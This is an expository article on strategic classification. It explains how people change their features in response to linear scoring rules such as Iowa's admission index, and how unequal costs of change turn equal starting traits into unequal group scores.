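# Strategic classification with a linear score: how people change their features and how group disparities follow

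## Scoring rules and the people who respond to them

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects know something about the rule and can change themselves in response. It draws on machine learning and game theory. A lender, a college or an employer turns facts about each applicant into a score, applicants find out what raises the score, and some of them spend money, time or effort to raise it. The decision-maker then scores a different population from the one it designed the rule for. Researchers at first treated this as a problem for the decision-maker, because its predictions become less accurate. Since 2019, part of the field has instead studied the applicants and what happens when the same change takes more money, time or effort for some of them than for others.

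### An admissions index

Iowa publishes a rule of this kind in full. The Iowa Board of Regents uses the *Regent Admission Index* to decide automatic admission for state residents at three public universities. The index is three times the applicant's composite score on the ACT (a standardised test scored out of 36), plus thirty times their high school grade-point average on a four-point scale, plus five times the number of years of approved core courses they took. Residents who score at least 245 and have taken the minimum required courses are admitted automatically, while anyone below 245 gets an individual review.

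Suppose a student has an ACT score of 22, a grade average of 3.2 and fifteen years of core courses, counted by adding the years in each subject (four years of English and three of mathematics make seven). The student's index is 66 + 96 + 75 = 237, which is eight points short. The student could make up the difference with three more ACT points, an extra 0.27 on the grade average or two more full-year core courses.

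Each of these can be raised in more than one way. The student could raise the ACT mark by learning more mathematics or by paying for a course in test-taking technique. Iowa State lets applicants withhold test scores, and it takes the higher of a weighted and an unweighted grade average if the school's weighting meets its policy. The course count depends partly on the high school, which assigns the codes that determine which of its courses count. The Iowa Board of Regents warns schools that inappropriate codes will only hurt their students' chances of success once they enrol, which implies that a score can rise even when preparation does not.

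Iowa has changed the weights in its formula. An earlier version, in the State of Iowa's *Adopted and Filed* rules, had the same cutoff of 245 but multiplied the ACT score by two and the grade point average by twenty, then added the student's class rank as a percentile. Under that formula, a student could gain by moving to a school with weaker classmates, an example of gaming given in Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*. The current formula omits class rank, so moving no longer raises a student's score in this way.

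Few scoring rules are this open. FICO, whose credit scores most American lenders use, publishes the weights of five categories: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and credit mix (10%). *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) points out that credit scoring companies do not disclose how they compute what goes into such categories. A borrower therefore knows roughly what matters but cannot calculate their own score as the Iowa student can.

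### Scores and what they stand in for

A *feature* is a number about a person that goes into the score, such as a test mark or a count of courses. The list x holds one person's features. A *scoring rule*, w, is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the *score* is the weighted sum w·x. Iowa's rule is w = (3, 30, 5) and the student above has x = (22, 3.2, 15), so the student's score is 237. This kind of score is linear, so under Iowa's rule one more ACT point adds three to the score whatever the student's other features are. A *pass mark* is the lowest score the decision-maker accepts.

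*True quality* is what the decision-maker wants to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay. Iowa's regents chose their three factors because they predict academic success, so academic success is the true quality and the index is a stand-in for it. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes features in general as a layer between the properties an evaluator cares about, which are hard to observe, and the decision. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) models true quality as w*·x, which has the same form as the score but its own weights, w*. Even a decision-maker who knows w* exactly may use different weights in the score, for instance by putting extra weight on a feature that people find easy to improve, to encourage them to improve it.

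When a score can differ from true quality, a change of features is *gaming* if it raises the score without raising true quality, and *improvement* if it raises true quality. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example of gaming. Studies have found that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A college could therefore use the number of books as a predictor, but only until parents heard about it and bought books that nobody reads.

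Other cases are harder to classify as gaming or improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who starts contributing becomes a better engineer if contributing teaches people to program, but not if skilled programmers contribute more simply because they are skilled. Either explanation is consistent with data in which skill and contributions are correlated. Miller and colleagues also warn that "gaming" and "improvement" usually carry a moral judgement, made from the point of view of whoever runs the system. As technical terms, they refer only to whether a person's true quality changed.

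The formula w*·x does not specify whether x means people's original features or their changed ones. Hardt and colleagues judge everyone by their original features, so every change counts as gaming by assumption. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) identify this as a key assumption of the standard framework and argue that it rarely holds in reality. Bechavod and colleagues instead apply w* to the changed features, so in their model a person who raises a feature with a positive weight in w*, and changes nothing else, has improved. Much of the disagreement over whether a decision-maker should discourage or welcome responses comes from this modelling choice.

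### The order of play

The model has four steps.

1. Each person starts with some features, which the decision-maker has not seen.
2. The decision-maker commits to a scoring rule and publishes it.
3. People look at the rule, compare what a change would gain them with what it would cost, and change their features or leave them alone.
4. The decision-maker sees only the changed features and applies the rule as published.

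Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm moves before its rival. The decision-maker is the *leader* and the people it scores are the *followers*. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to its move first, and the followers see that move before choosing their own. The leader can therefore work out how people would respond to each rule it might publish, then pick the rule that does best after they respond.

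The alternative, a game in which both sides choose at once without knowing the other's choice, describes admissions in Iowa poorly because the regents put an index calculator on their website. The fourth step also matters a good deal, because a university that receives an ACT score of 25 cannot tell whether the student got it on the first attempt or started at 22 and paid for coaching.

The third step assumes that people know the rule. This is nearly true for Iowa. Bechavod and colleagues call the assumption far-fetched for credit scores, many of which are proprietary, and suggest that applicants infer the rule from what happened to their friends.

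What people do in the third step also depends on what they want, and Podimata distinguishes two versions in the literature. In one, the benefit is the score itself, as for a borrower whose interest rate falls a little with each extra point. In the other, people care only about reaching the pass mark. Hardt and colleagues code rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, so a rejected person gains 2 by being accepted and moves only if the minimum cost of getting there is less than 2. People who already pass stay where they are.

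The Iowa index is mostly a pass-mark rule, though a student below the mark can still get in through individual review. A student at 237 has good reason to seek the eight points needed to reach the mark, while one at 260 gains nothing in automatic admission from another ten.

### From spam filters to unequal groups

The model began with spam filtering, which early researchers treated as a zero-sum game between the filter and the people trying to get past it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, thought this too pessimistic, because a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details doesn't want the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. They also doubted that the two sides choose simultaneously, since a spammer can send test messages and see which get through. So in their model the filter's designer moves first, as the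 leader, and the senders of email respond, as the follower. They already used a linear rule and a cost equal to half the squared distance between the old features and the new.

Hardt and colleagues applied the game to ordinary applicants instead of spammers and gave the field its name. They call the decision-maker the Jury and the person being judged the Contestant. A zero-sum game fits this setting even less well than it fits spam, since a good college and a good student both gain when the college admits the student. They accept that a decision-maker might try to keep its rule secret, but they consider secrecy unreliable because outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They therefore wanted a rule that stays accurate after everyone has seen it.

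"Strategic Classification", the paper that named the field, gives an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are *separable*. Roughly, this means that every set of features has its own price, and moving from one to another costs the difference. For example, suppose that the truly promising students are those whose homes had more than 50 books to begin with, and that admission is worth the price of 100 books to any family. The college can then require 150 books. Families that started above 50 will buy what they lack, families at 50 or below will not find it worthwhile, and the college will admit exactly the students it wanted, though a family with 60 books will have to buy 90 more. For general costs, the paper proves that even getting near the best rule is computationally intractable. Squared-distance costs are not separable, so the quadratic costs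 common in later work on groups are more like those of Brückner and Scheffer than the separable costs in this paper.

Adjusting the cutoff for the number of books works because every family faces the same prices. Jury knows those prices, so it can work out how many books any family would buy to qualify. If books cost some families twice as much, no single cutoff works for both groups.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) independently dropped the assumption of equal costs. Both papers appeared at the same conference in January 2019. In this line of work, a *group* is a set of people who face the same costs of changing their features, though in some later models it is a set of people who share the same information about the rule. Hu and colleagues use "cost"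 to mean not only money but everything that bears on the effort a change takes. They give the example of preparing for the SAT admissions test, where access to courses and books tends to vary with income and race.

Podimata sorts the research since then by its main concern: keeping rules accurate under gaming, the effects on different groups, and rules that lead people to improve. The first concern remains prominent. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), existing work deals mainly with people who alter their features to cross a threshold, though it often lets the costs of doing so differ between groups.

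### Equal traits, unequal prices

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of features before a decision-maker publishes a scoring rule. Their average true quality is then equal, and so are their average scores under any linear rule. The decision-maker publishes one linear rule for both groups, and everyone understands it and responds as well as they can. The groups differ only in the cost of a given change of features, which is smaller for the *lower-cost group* than for the *higher-cost group*. The *score gap* is the average gain in score in the lower-cost group minus the average gain in the higher-cost group. If it is not zero, the groups end up with different average scores even though they started with the same distribution of features.

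If changing features is harder for one group than for another, the decision-maker will mistake that difference in difficulty for a difference in merit, because it sees features only after people have changed them. Hu and colleagues note that decision-makers can rarely correct for this by publishing a separate rule for each group, especially where the law protects the characteristic that defines the group.

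The following example uses illustrative numbers from Avasarala and colleagues. There are two features, say a test result and a coursework record. The rule is w = (1, 0.5), so a unit of the first feature adds one point to the score and a unit of the second adds half a point. People want to maximize their score minus their cost, which is measured in the same units.

The cost of changing a feature is half its coefficient times the square of the change, so a change of two units costs four times as much as a change of one. The coefficients for the two features are 2 and 1 in the lower-cost group, and 4 and 3 in the higher-cost group. Changing one feature doesn't affect the cost of changing the other.

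| | Points gained per unit | Cost of a one-unit change, lower-cost group | Cost of a one-unit change, higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Changing the first feature costs the higher-cost group twice as much as it costs the other group, and changing the second costs it three times as much. The two groups therefore have reason to differ in which features they favour as well as in how much they change them.

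## How a person chooses which features to change

Suppose a person in the lower-cost group can change only the first feature, and the person's benefit equals their score. Each unit of change adds one point to the score, and a change of δ units costs ½ × 2δ² = δ². The first tenth of a unit adds 0.1 to the score and costs 0.01. The fifth tenth also adds 0.1 but costs 0.09, and the sixth would cost 0.11, which is more than it adds. So the person stops at half a unit.

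People keep changing a feature until the next small step adds as much to their cost as to their score. If the feature has weight w and cost coefficient a, each unit of change raises the score by w. After a change of δ, the cost rises at a rate of aδ per unit, which increases with δ. The two rates are equal when δ = w/a.

### The formula for several features

With several features, a person chooses the whole feature-change vector Δx at once, to make

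w·(x + Δx) − ½ ΔxᵀAΔx

as large as possible. The first term is the new score and the second is the cost. The cost matrix A is a square table with one row and one column per feature. For two features, ΔxᵀAΔx is shorthand for a₁₁Δx₁² + 2a₁₂Δx₁Δx₂ + a₂₂Δx₂², where a₁₁ and a₂₂ sit on the diagonal of the table and a₁₂ sits off it. In the running example A is diag(2, 1) for the lower-cost group, meaning 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and diag(4, 3) for the higher-cost group.

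At the maximum, a small adjustment to any one feature makes no difference, so the slope of the expression with respect to each entry of Δx is zero. Mathematicians call the list of these slopes the gradient. The new score contributes w to it. The cost contributes −AΔx, because the ½ cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating a square. Therefore

w − AΔx = 0, so AΔx = w, and Δx = A⁻¹w.

The matrix A converts a list of changes into a list of marginal costs, meaning what a little more of each change would cost. Its inverse, A⁻¹, converts a list of marginal costs back into the changes that produce them. Since people stop where marginal costs equal the weights, applying A⁻¹ to the weights gives their response. When A is diagonal, this divides each weight by its own coefficient, as in the case of one feature.

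Avasarala and colleagues derive the formula in this way for people who see a blurred version of the rule and treat it as the true one. Without the blur, the formula is A⁻¹w. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) has the same cost function and response in a model of people who change how they use their phones to get a larger payment.

The derivation requires A to be *positive definite*, which means that ΔxᵀAΔx is positive for every nonzero change Δx, so every change has a positive cost. A diagonal matrix is positive definite if every number on its diagonal is positive. If A also has nonzero entries off the diagonal, a positive diagonal is not enough. For example, if A is a two-by-two matrix with ones on the diagonal and twos off it, raising one feature by a unit and lowering the other by a unit costs ½(1 − 4 + 1) = −1. Doubling that change would cost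 −4, so people could make themselves better off without limit and there would be no best response.

Because A is positive definite, it has an inverse and the solution A⁻¹w is a maximum. A person whose changes differ from A⁻¹w by a list of errors e is worse off by exactly ½eᵀAe, which is small when the errors are small.

For the running example, with w = (1, 0.5), the formula gives these results:

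| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in first feature | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Change in second feature | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Gain in score | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| Cost | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Gain minus cost | 0.375 | 0.167 |

The first feature has twice the weight of the second, yet people in the lower-cost group change both by the same amount, because their cost coefficient for the second is half as large. If the change in the first feature is plotted on the horizontal axis and the change in the second on the vertical axis, all changes that add the same number of points lie on a straight line, and all changes with the same cost lie on an ellipse around the origin. The best response is a point where an ellipse just touches a line. If both features had the same cost coefficient, the ellipses would be circles and people would change the first feature by two units for each unit of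 the second. The lower-cost group's ellipses are longer in the vertical direction, so people in that group change the second feature by more than they would with circles, and the ratio becomes one to one. The higher-cost group's ellipses are closer to circles, and the ratio is three to two.

### When one change alters the price of another

The off-diagonal zeros in the running example mean that changing one feature does not affect how much effort it takes to change the other, which is often unrealistic. An applicant who studies mathematics for an admissions test has already done part of the work for a better mathematics grade. But hours spent on test preparation are not available for the debating club.

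An off-diagonal entry captures such links. If it is negative, raising both features together costs less than the sum of raising each separately, and if it is positive, it costs more. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give an example with two features, SAT score and number of extracurricular activities. They put 3 and 6 on the diagonal, which makes activities twice as expensive to change. They reason that SAT preparation typically costs between $100 and $1,400, mostly within one year, whereas a family may spend $2,000 to $6,000 on a single activity over three or four years of high school. They set the off-diagonal entry to 1.

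The next table shows Δx = A⁻¹w for that diagonal, the running example's weights (1, 0.5), and three values of the off-diagonal entry.

| Off-diagonal entry | Change in first feature | Change in second feature | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (each change helps the other) | 0.382 | 0.147 | 0.456 |
| 0 (no link) | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.375 |
| 1 (the changes compete) | 0.324 | 0.029 | 0.338 |

The link barely affects the feature that is cheap and heavily weighted, but it makes a fivefold difference to the other.

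A positive off-diagonal entry can even lead people to lower a feature that counts in their favour. Alhanouti and colleagues simulate which applicants are qualified using weights of 0.85 for the SAT and 0.15 for activities, based on a survey of what colleges consider important. If a college scored applicants with those weights and the off-diagonal entry were 1, an applicant's best response would be to raise the SAT feature by 0.29 and reduce activities by 0.02. Cutting back a little on activities makes SAT preparation easier, which more than makes up for the lost points.

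Researchers can estimate the whole matrix if they control the rule. Björkegren and colleagues did this in Kenya, in an experiment with 1,557 people and an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks they paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour, such as the number of calls they made. When only one behaviour has a weight, A⁻¹w is that weight times a single column of A⁻¹, so the resulting changes in all the behaviours reveal that column. Repeating this for each behaviour fills in the matrix. They found that people could change outgoing communications more easily than incoming ones, and text messages more easily than calls. The variability of a person's talk time was harder to manipulate than its average.

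### What follows from the formula

The starting features x do not appear in A⁻¹w, so an applicant with a weak record and one with a strong record make the same changes if they have the same cost matrix. The score is linear, so a unit of change in a feature adds the same amount to everyone's score, and the cost depends only on the size of the change. Applicants with the same costs therefore keep their ranking among themselves. Björkegren and colleagues point out that manipulation doesn't hurt the accuracy of predictions when everyone has the same costs, though people may still spend a great deal on it. When costs differ, manipulation can reduce accuracy and distort comparisons between groups.

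The gain in score is w·Δx, which equals wᵀA⁻¹w. When A is diagonal, this is the sum of each squared weight divided by its cost coefficient. In the lower-cost group, the gain is 1/2 + 0.25/1 = 0.75. The gain is positive whenever at least one weight is nonzero, because the inverse of a positive definite matrix is also positive definite. Doubling every weight doubles each feature change and so quadruples the gain. Doubling every cost coefficient halves the gain.

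The cost of the best response is exactly half the gain, whatever A is, so the person keeps the other half. Substituting Δx = A⁻¹w gives a gain wᵀΔx of wᵀA⁻¹w and a cost ½ΔxᵀAΔx of ½wᵀA⁻¹w. With one feature, you can see this on a graph. The marginal benefit is a flat line at height w, and the marginal cost is a straight line that rises from zero and meets it where the person stops. Up to that point, the total benefit is the area of the rectangle under the flat line, and the total cost is the area of the triangle under the rising line, which is half the rectangle.

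Papers differ on whether the cost includes the factor of ½. Horowitz and Rosenfeld leave it out, as does *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022). Where the score itself is the benefit, a cost of ΔxᵀAΔx makes the best response ½A⁻¹w, half as large as it would be with the ½ and the same matrix. The gain also halves, and the cost is still half the gain. The two conventions are equivalent, since doubling the matrix converts one into the other, but mixing them produces wrong numbers. Avasarala and colleagues include the ½ in their cost function and proofs but omit it from their printed definition of the utility gap. Taken literally, that definition would make everyone's gain minus cost zero when they know the rule.

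### Closing a shortfall

Under a pass-mark rule, a person who is s points short has to find the lowest-cost change that adds s points and decide whether acceptance is worth that cost. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) formulates this as minimizing cost subject to passing the mark and keeping the cost below the value of acceptance.

In the cheapest change, every feature offers the same number of points for a little more spending. Otherwise the person could save money by doing slightly less of one change and slightly more of another. The marginal costs AΔx must then be proportional to the weights, so Δx = λA⁻¹w for some number λ. This change adds λwᵀA⁻¹w points. Setting that equal to s gives

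Δx = sA⁻¹w / (wᵀA⁻¹w), at a cost of s² / (2wᵀA⁻¹w).

People move in the same direction as when the score is the benefit, but only as far as the mark. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, prove this for diagonal costs. (Their separate formula for equal costs, as printed, lacks a division by the length of the weight vector. Without it, people would generally miss the mark.)

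The formula gives a person's *reach*, the largest shortfall they find worth closing. If acceptance is worth 1, people act when s²/(2wᵀA⁻¹w) is at most 1, so their reach is √(2wᵀA⁻¹w). In the running example, this is √1.5, or 1.22 points, for the lower-cost group and √0.667, or 0.82 points, for the higher-cost group.

| Shortfall | Lower-cost group: changes and cost | Higher-cost group: changes and cost |
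|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.2), cost 0.06 | (0.225, 0.15), cost 0.135 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 0.4), cost 0.24 | (0.45, 0.3), cost 0.54 |
| 1.0 | (0.667, 0.667), cost 0.667 | would cost 1.5, so no change |
| 1.3 | would cost 1.127, so no change | would cost 2.535, so no change |

How much people change their features now depends on where they start. People just below the mark make small changes, people further down make larger ones, and everyone who moves ends up exactly at the mark. People whose distance from the mark exceeds their reach change nothing, so the size of the change drops abruptly to zero at that distance. A lower-cost person who is 1.22 points short raises both features by 0.81, while one who is 1.23 points short leaves them alone. The person who is 1.22 points short gains almost nothing, because the changes cost nearly as much as acceptance is worth.

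Only people in a band below the mark change their features, and this doesn't depend on the cost being quadratic. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) describes the same pattern for any cost that rises steadily with the increase in a single number summarising each person. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) defines the equivalent of reach for a broad family of costs, as the largest increase in the score that a person can achieve at a cost no greater than the value of acceptance.

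Reach grows with the value of acceptance, but less than proportionally. If acceptance is worth 2, as it is when rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, the lower-cost group's reach is 1.73 instead of 1.22. Ebrahimi and colleagues also give each person a budget. Someone who values acceptance at 1 but has a budget of only 0.5 has the same reach as someone who values it at 0.5.

Omitting the ½ here doubles the cost of closing a given shortfall but doesn't alter which changes a person makes to close it. Reach therefore falls by a factor of √2, to 0.87 and 0.58 in the running example.

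### If each unit costs the same

Many papers use linear costs instead, in which the tenth unit of a change costs as much as the first. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, give each feature a fixed cost per unit of increase and make decreases free. People then have no reason to spread their effort across features, so they close the whole shortfall by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. Their reach is the prize times that ratio.

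In the running example, a one-unit change in the first and second features costs 1 and 0.5 in the lower-cost group, and 2 and 1.5 in the higher-cost group. If these costs per unit are fixed, a higher-cost person gains half a point per unit of cost from the first feature and a third of a point from the second, so this person changes only the first and has a reach of 0.5. A lower-cost person gains one point per unit of cost from either feature and is indifferent between them. Shrivastava and colleagues break such ties by picking the feature listed first. But if the decision-maker raised the second weight from 0.5 to 0.51, everyone in the lower-cost group who responds would switch to the second feature. Under quadratic costs, with the score as the benefit, the same adjustment would move their change in the second feature from 0.5 to 0.51.

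Linear costs also work poorly when the score itself is the benefit. If raising some feature adds more than one point to the score per unit of cost, people should raise it without limit, and if no feature does, they should change nothing. Quadratic costs always give a finite answer between these extremes, which makes them convenient for studying how much people change.

In a pass-mark model, either kind of cost can be written as a function of how far a person's score falls short of the mark. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* uses this to reduce problems with many features to problems with one. Linear costs are proportional to the shortfall and quadratic costs to its square, so halving the shortfall cuts the quadratic cost to a quarter. Quadratic costs therefore make small shortfalls easier to close than linear costs do, and large shortfalls harder.

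A person's choice also depends on whether lowering one feature can offset the cost of raising another. Shrivastava and colleagues count each feature's increase separately, so it cannot. Hardt and colleagues use a linear cost, which multiplies each change by its price, adds the results and charges the total if it is positive. Suppose both features have a price of 1 and the rule's weights are still (1, 0.5). Under the linear cost, a person can raise the first feature by one unit, lower the second by one unit and gain half a point at no cost. A linear rule prevents such free gains only if its weights are proportional to the prices.

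Real costs may lie between linear and quadratic. In an experiment on college applications, Ebrahimi and colleagues told participants they had ten hours to divide among features such as a résumé and a cover letter. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature would raise it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each hour after that by 1 point. The cost is linear within each step but approximates a quadratic over several steps. With two equally weighted features, the best plan is to spend four hours on each and the remaining two on either or both.

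### What a quadratic cost assumes

Under a quadratic cost, the first small change to a feature costs almost nothing. In the lower-cost group, for example, raising the first feature by 0.01 units adds 0.01 to the score and costs 0.0001. So when there are no links between features and the benefit is the score itself, everyone changes every feature with a nonzero weight, however small.

A quadratic cost should be a fair approximation for small changes, because any smooth cost that is lowest at a person's starting features is roughly quadratic near them. Björkegren and colleagues call these starting features "bliss" behaviour, meaning what the person would choose if nobody were scoring them. Someone who already makes as many phone calls as they like loses very little by making one more.

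The argument fails if there is a fee to start changing a feature, such as the price of enrolling on a course. In the lower-cost group, the best change in the first feature is worth 0.25 after costs, and the best change in the second is worth 0.125. If starting on either feature cost an extra 0.15, people in this group would leave the second unchanged, but the formula would still give an increase of half a unit.

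The model also puts no upper limit on features. An ACT score cannot exceed 36, but A⁻¹w gives the same increase for a student who already has 36 as for one who has 20. A ceiling causes particular trouble under a pass mark, because the person has to make up the whole shortfall with the remaining features. If a lower-cost person is 0.6 points short and cannot raise the first feature any further, closing the gap with the second feature alone takes a change of 1.2 units and costs 0.72, three times the usual 0.24. The person's reach drops from 1.22 to 0.71. The same calculation applies to features that nobody can change, such as age. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) holds such features fixed and has people reach the mark by changing the others. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everybody has room to raise any feature by any amount that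 costs no more than the prize is worth.

Another assumption is that lowering a feature takes as much effort as raising it. This is clearly wrong for debt, which is much easier to run up than to pay off. The assumption usually does no harm, because if features aren't linked and people know the rule, they only move a feature in the direction that raises their score. It does matter when features compete, as with the applicant who cuts back on activities to study for the SAT, or when someone is mistaken about whether a feature counts for or against them.

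The formula takes the cost matrix A as given, but a decision-maker's choices can change it. Alhanouti and colleagues cite the American colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the following years, the demand for test preparation and its price both fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Later applicants therefore faced a different A than earlier ones.

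## How unequal costs turn equal traits into unequal scores

Let A₁ be the cost matrix of the lower-cost group and A₂ that of the higher-cost group, and give both groups the same distribution of starting features. Their average starting scores are then equal, at some number m. If everyone knows the rule and the benefit is the score itself, each person in the lower-cost group gains wᵀA₁⁻¹w points and each person in the higher-cost group gains wᵀA₂⁻¹w. The group averages become m + wᵀA₁⁻¹w and m + wᵀA₂⁻¹w. Subtracting one from the other removes m:

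score gap = wᵀ(A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹)w.

Avasarala and colleagues derive the same formula. When both matrices are diagonal, each feature adds its squared weight times the difference between the groups' inverse cost coefficients to the score gap. In the running example, the first feature adds 1 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.25 and the second adds 0.25 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.167, so the score gap is 0.417. The cost of people's changes equals half of what they gain in score, so the utility gap is half as large, at 0.208.

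Doubling every weight raises the stakes and quadruples the gap. Milli and colleagues study the case where every change costs one group κ times as much as the other. With quadratic costs, the higher-cost group then gains 1/κ as many points, so the gap is 1 − 1/κ of the lower-cost group's gain, which is half when κ is 2 and 90% when κ is 10. The gap can never exceed that gain, because people who find every change too costly still keep the score they started with.

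### Overtaking

Two applicants, one from each group, both have a first feature of 4 and a second of 2, so each starts with a score of 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The lower-cost applicant raises both features by 0.5 and finishes at 5.75. The higher-cost applicant raises the first by 0.25 and the second by 0.167 and finishes at 5.33.

Another higher-cost applicant starts at 5.3, also gains 0.33, and finishes at 5.63. This applicant started 0.3 ahead of the lower-cost applicant but finishes 0.12 behind. The same happens to any higher-cost applicant whose initial lead is smaller than the score gap.

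A gap of 0.417 reverses the order of two people more often when starting scores are close together. Suppose starting scores in both groups follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. If you pick one person at random from each group, there is about a 12% chance that the higher-cost person started ahead and finished behind. The chance rises to 22% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and falls to about 2% with a standard deviation of 5.

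The decision-maker cannot tell from the final scores who has overtaken whom. A score of 5.6 could belong to a lower-cost applicant who started at 4.85 or a higher-cost one who started at 5.27. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe two kinds of information as muddled in what the decision-maker sees: what people would have done without the rule, which it wants to know, and how easily they can respond to the rule.

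Similar overtaking occurred in a simulation of hiring in which AI models both wrote and judged the applications. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, matched fifty real CVs to each of ten jobs and had each judging model rank the candidates by CV alone. They then gave the top 25 candidates cover letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another. Even when the same model wrote every letter, weaker candidates displaced about 8% of the stronger ones. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. Displacement was then 7.3 percentage points higher than when everyone used the same model, a difference of 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates.

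The two laptop models did worst overall. Pagan and colleagues assume that applicants who can't pay have nothing better than these models, which probably overstates the inequality, since several companies offer free chatbots. The simulation shows that unequal tools can reorder candidates whose CVs have not changed, but it does not test the formula, because nobody in it chose how much to spend.

### When every change is cheaper for one group

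In the running example, the gap favours the lower-cost group under every rule with at least one nonzero weight. If a lower-cost applicant copied a higher-cost applicant's changes, they would gain the same 0.333 points at a cost of 0.076 instead of 0.167, leaving a larger gain after costs. The lower-cost applicant's own best response is at least as good as the copy, so the utility gap is positive. The score gap is also positive, because each applicant's best response raises their score by exactly twice their gain after costs.

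The argument works for any pair of matrices where A₂ − A₁ is positive definite, so every possible change costs the higher-cost group more. Avasarala and colleagues assume this throughout. Under this assumption, the gap closes only if every weight is zero.

The step from utility to score relies on the quadratic cost. Suppose instead that people can buy a book, which adds half a point, or take a course, which adds a whole point. The book costs 0.2 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, and the course costs 0.85 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Although both options cost the first group less, its members do best with the book, which leaves them 0.3 better off. Members of the second group do best with the course, which leaves them only 0.1 better off but raises their score twice as much. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that each further step up, from any point, cost the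 lower-cost group no more than the other group. This example breaks that condition because going from half a point to a full point costs 0.65 in the first group and 0.45 in the second.

"Every change" also has to include changes to several features at once. Suppose one group's cost matrix has threes on the diagonal and twos off it, while the other's is diag(4, 4). People in the first group might have cheap tutoring in two subjects but so little free time that work on one interferes with work on the other. Raising either feature alone costs them less than it costs the other group, but raising both by one unit costs them 5, compared with 4 for the other group. Under a rule with weights (1, 1), the first group gains 0.4 points and the other gains 0.5.

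### When each group has its own cheap feature

In this example, the first feature is a test mark that people can raise with paid coaching, and the second is a record of voluntary work. A money-rich group has cost matrix diag(1, 4) and a time-rich group has diag(4, 1), so neither group has lower costs on both features. The table gives the score gap as the money-rich group's gain minus the time-rich group's.

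| Rule | Gain, money-rich group | Gain, time-rich group | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.063 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| (1, 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |

For these costs, the gap is 0.75(w₁² − w₂²), so the group that can more easily change the feature with the larger weight scores higher. A decision-maker who picks weights purely for accuracy also determines which group gains, perhaps without noticing. With equal weights the gap disappears, but the groups still change their features differently. The money-rich group raises the test mark by 1 and voluntary work by 0.25, while the time-rich group raises the test mark by 0.25 and voluntary work by 1.

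The Kenyan phone experiment can't settle which kind of inequality is more common, because Björkegren and colleagues gave each person a single number for how easily they could game, and this number scaled the costs of all behaviours together. They therefore assumed that anyone better at changing one behaviour was better at changing all of them. They estimated that gaming was about 10% easier for people who reported strong technical skills, and 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th. In their model, gains in score differ by the same ratios.

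The running example, where one group gains 2.25 times as many points as the other, is therefore much closer to the measured spread between individuals than to the one measured group difference. The figure of 2.5 should also be treated with some caution, because it depends on how far noisy estimates of each person's ability were shrunk towards the average.

### Where unequal responses come from

Money is the most obvious source of unequal costs. Hu and colleagues give the example of families who can pay for test preparation and several sittings of the SAT, and Milli and colleagues that of wealthy people who buy followers to pass as influencers on social media. Time can matter as much as money. Many universities let academics of either sex delay their tenure decision by a year after the birth of a child. Milli and colleagues cite evidence that such policies widened the gap between the shares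 of men and women who got tenure. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, so men got more research done during the extra year.

People may also respond less because they care less about the score. If a person values each point at v instead of 1, their best response maximizes v(w·Δx) − ½ΔxᵀAΔx, which gives Δx = vA⁻¹w. Someone who values each point at 1 and has the cost matrix A/v responds in the same way, so caring half as much about the score has the same effect as having costs twice as high. Frankel and Kartik use this equivalence to let one number stand for a website owner's skill at search-engine optimisation, interest in it or resources for it.

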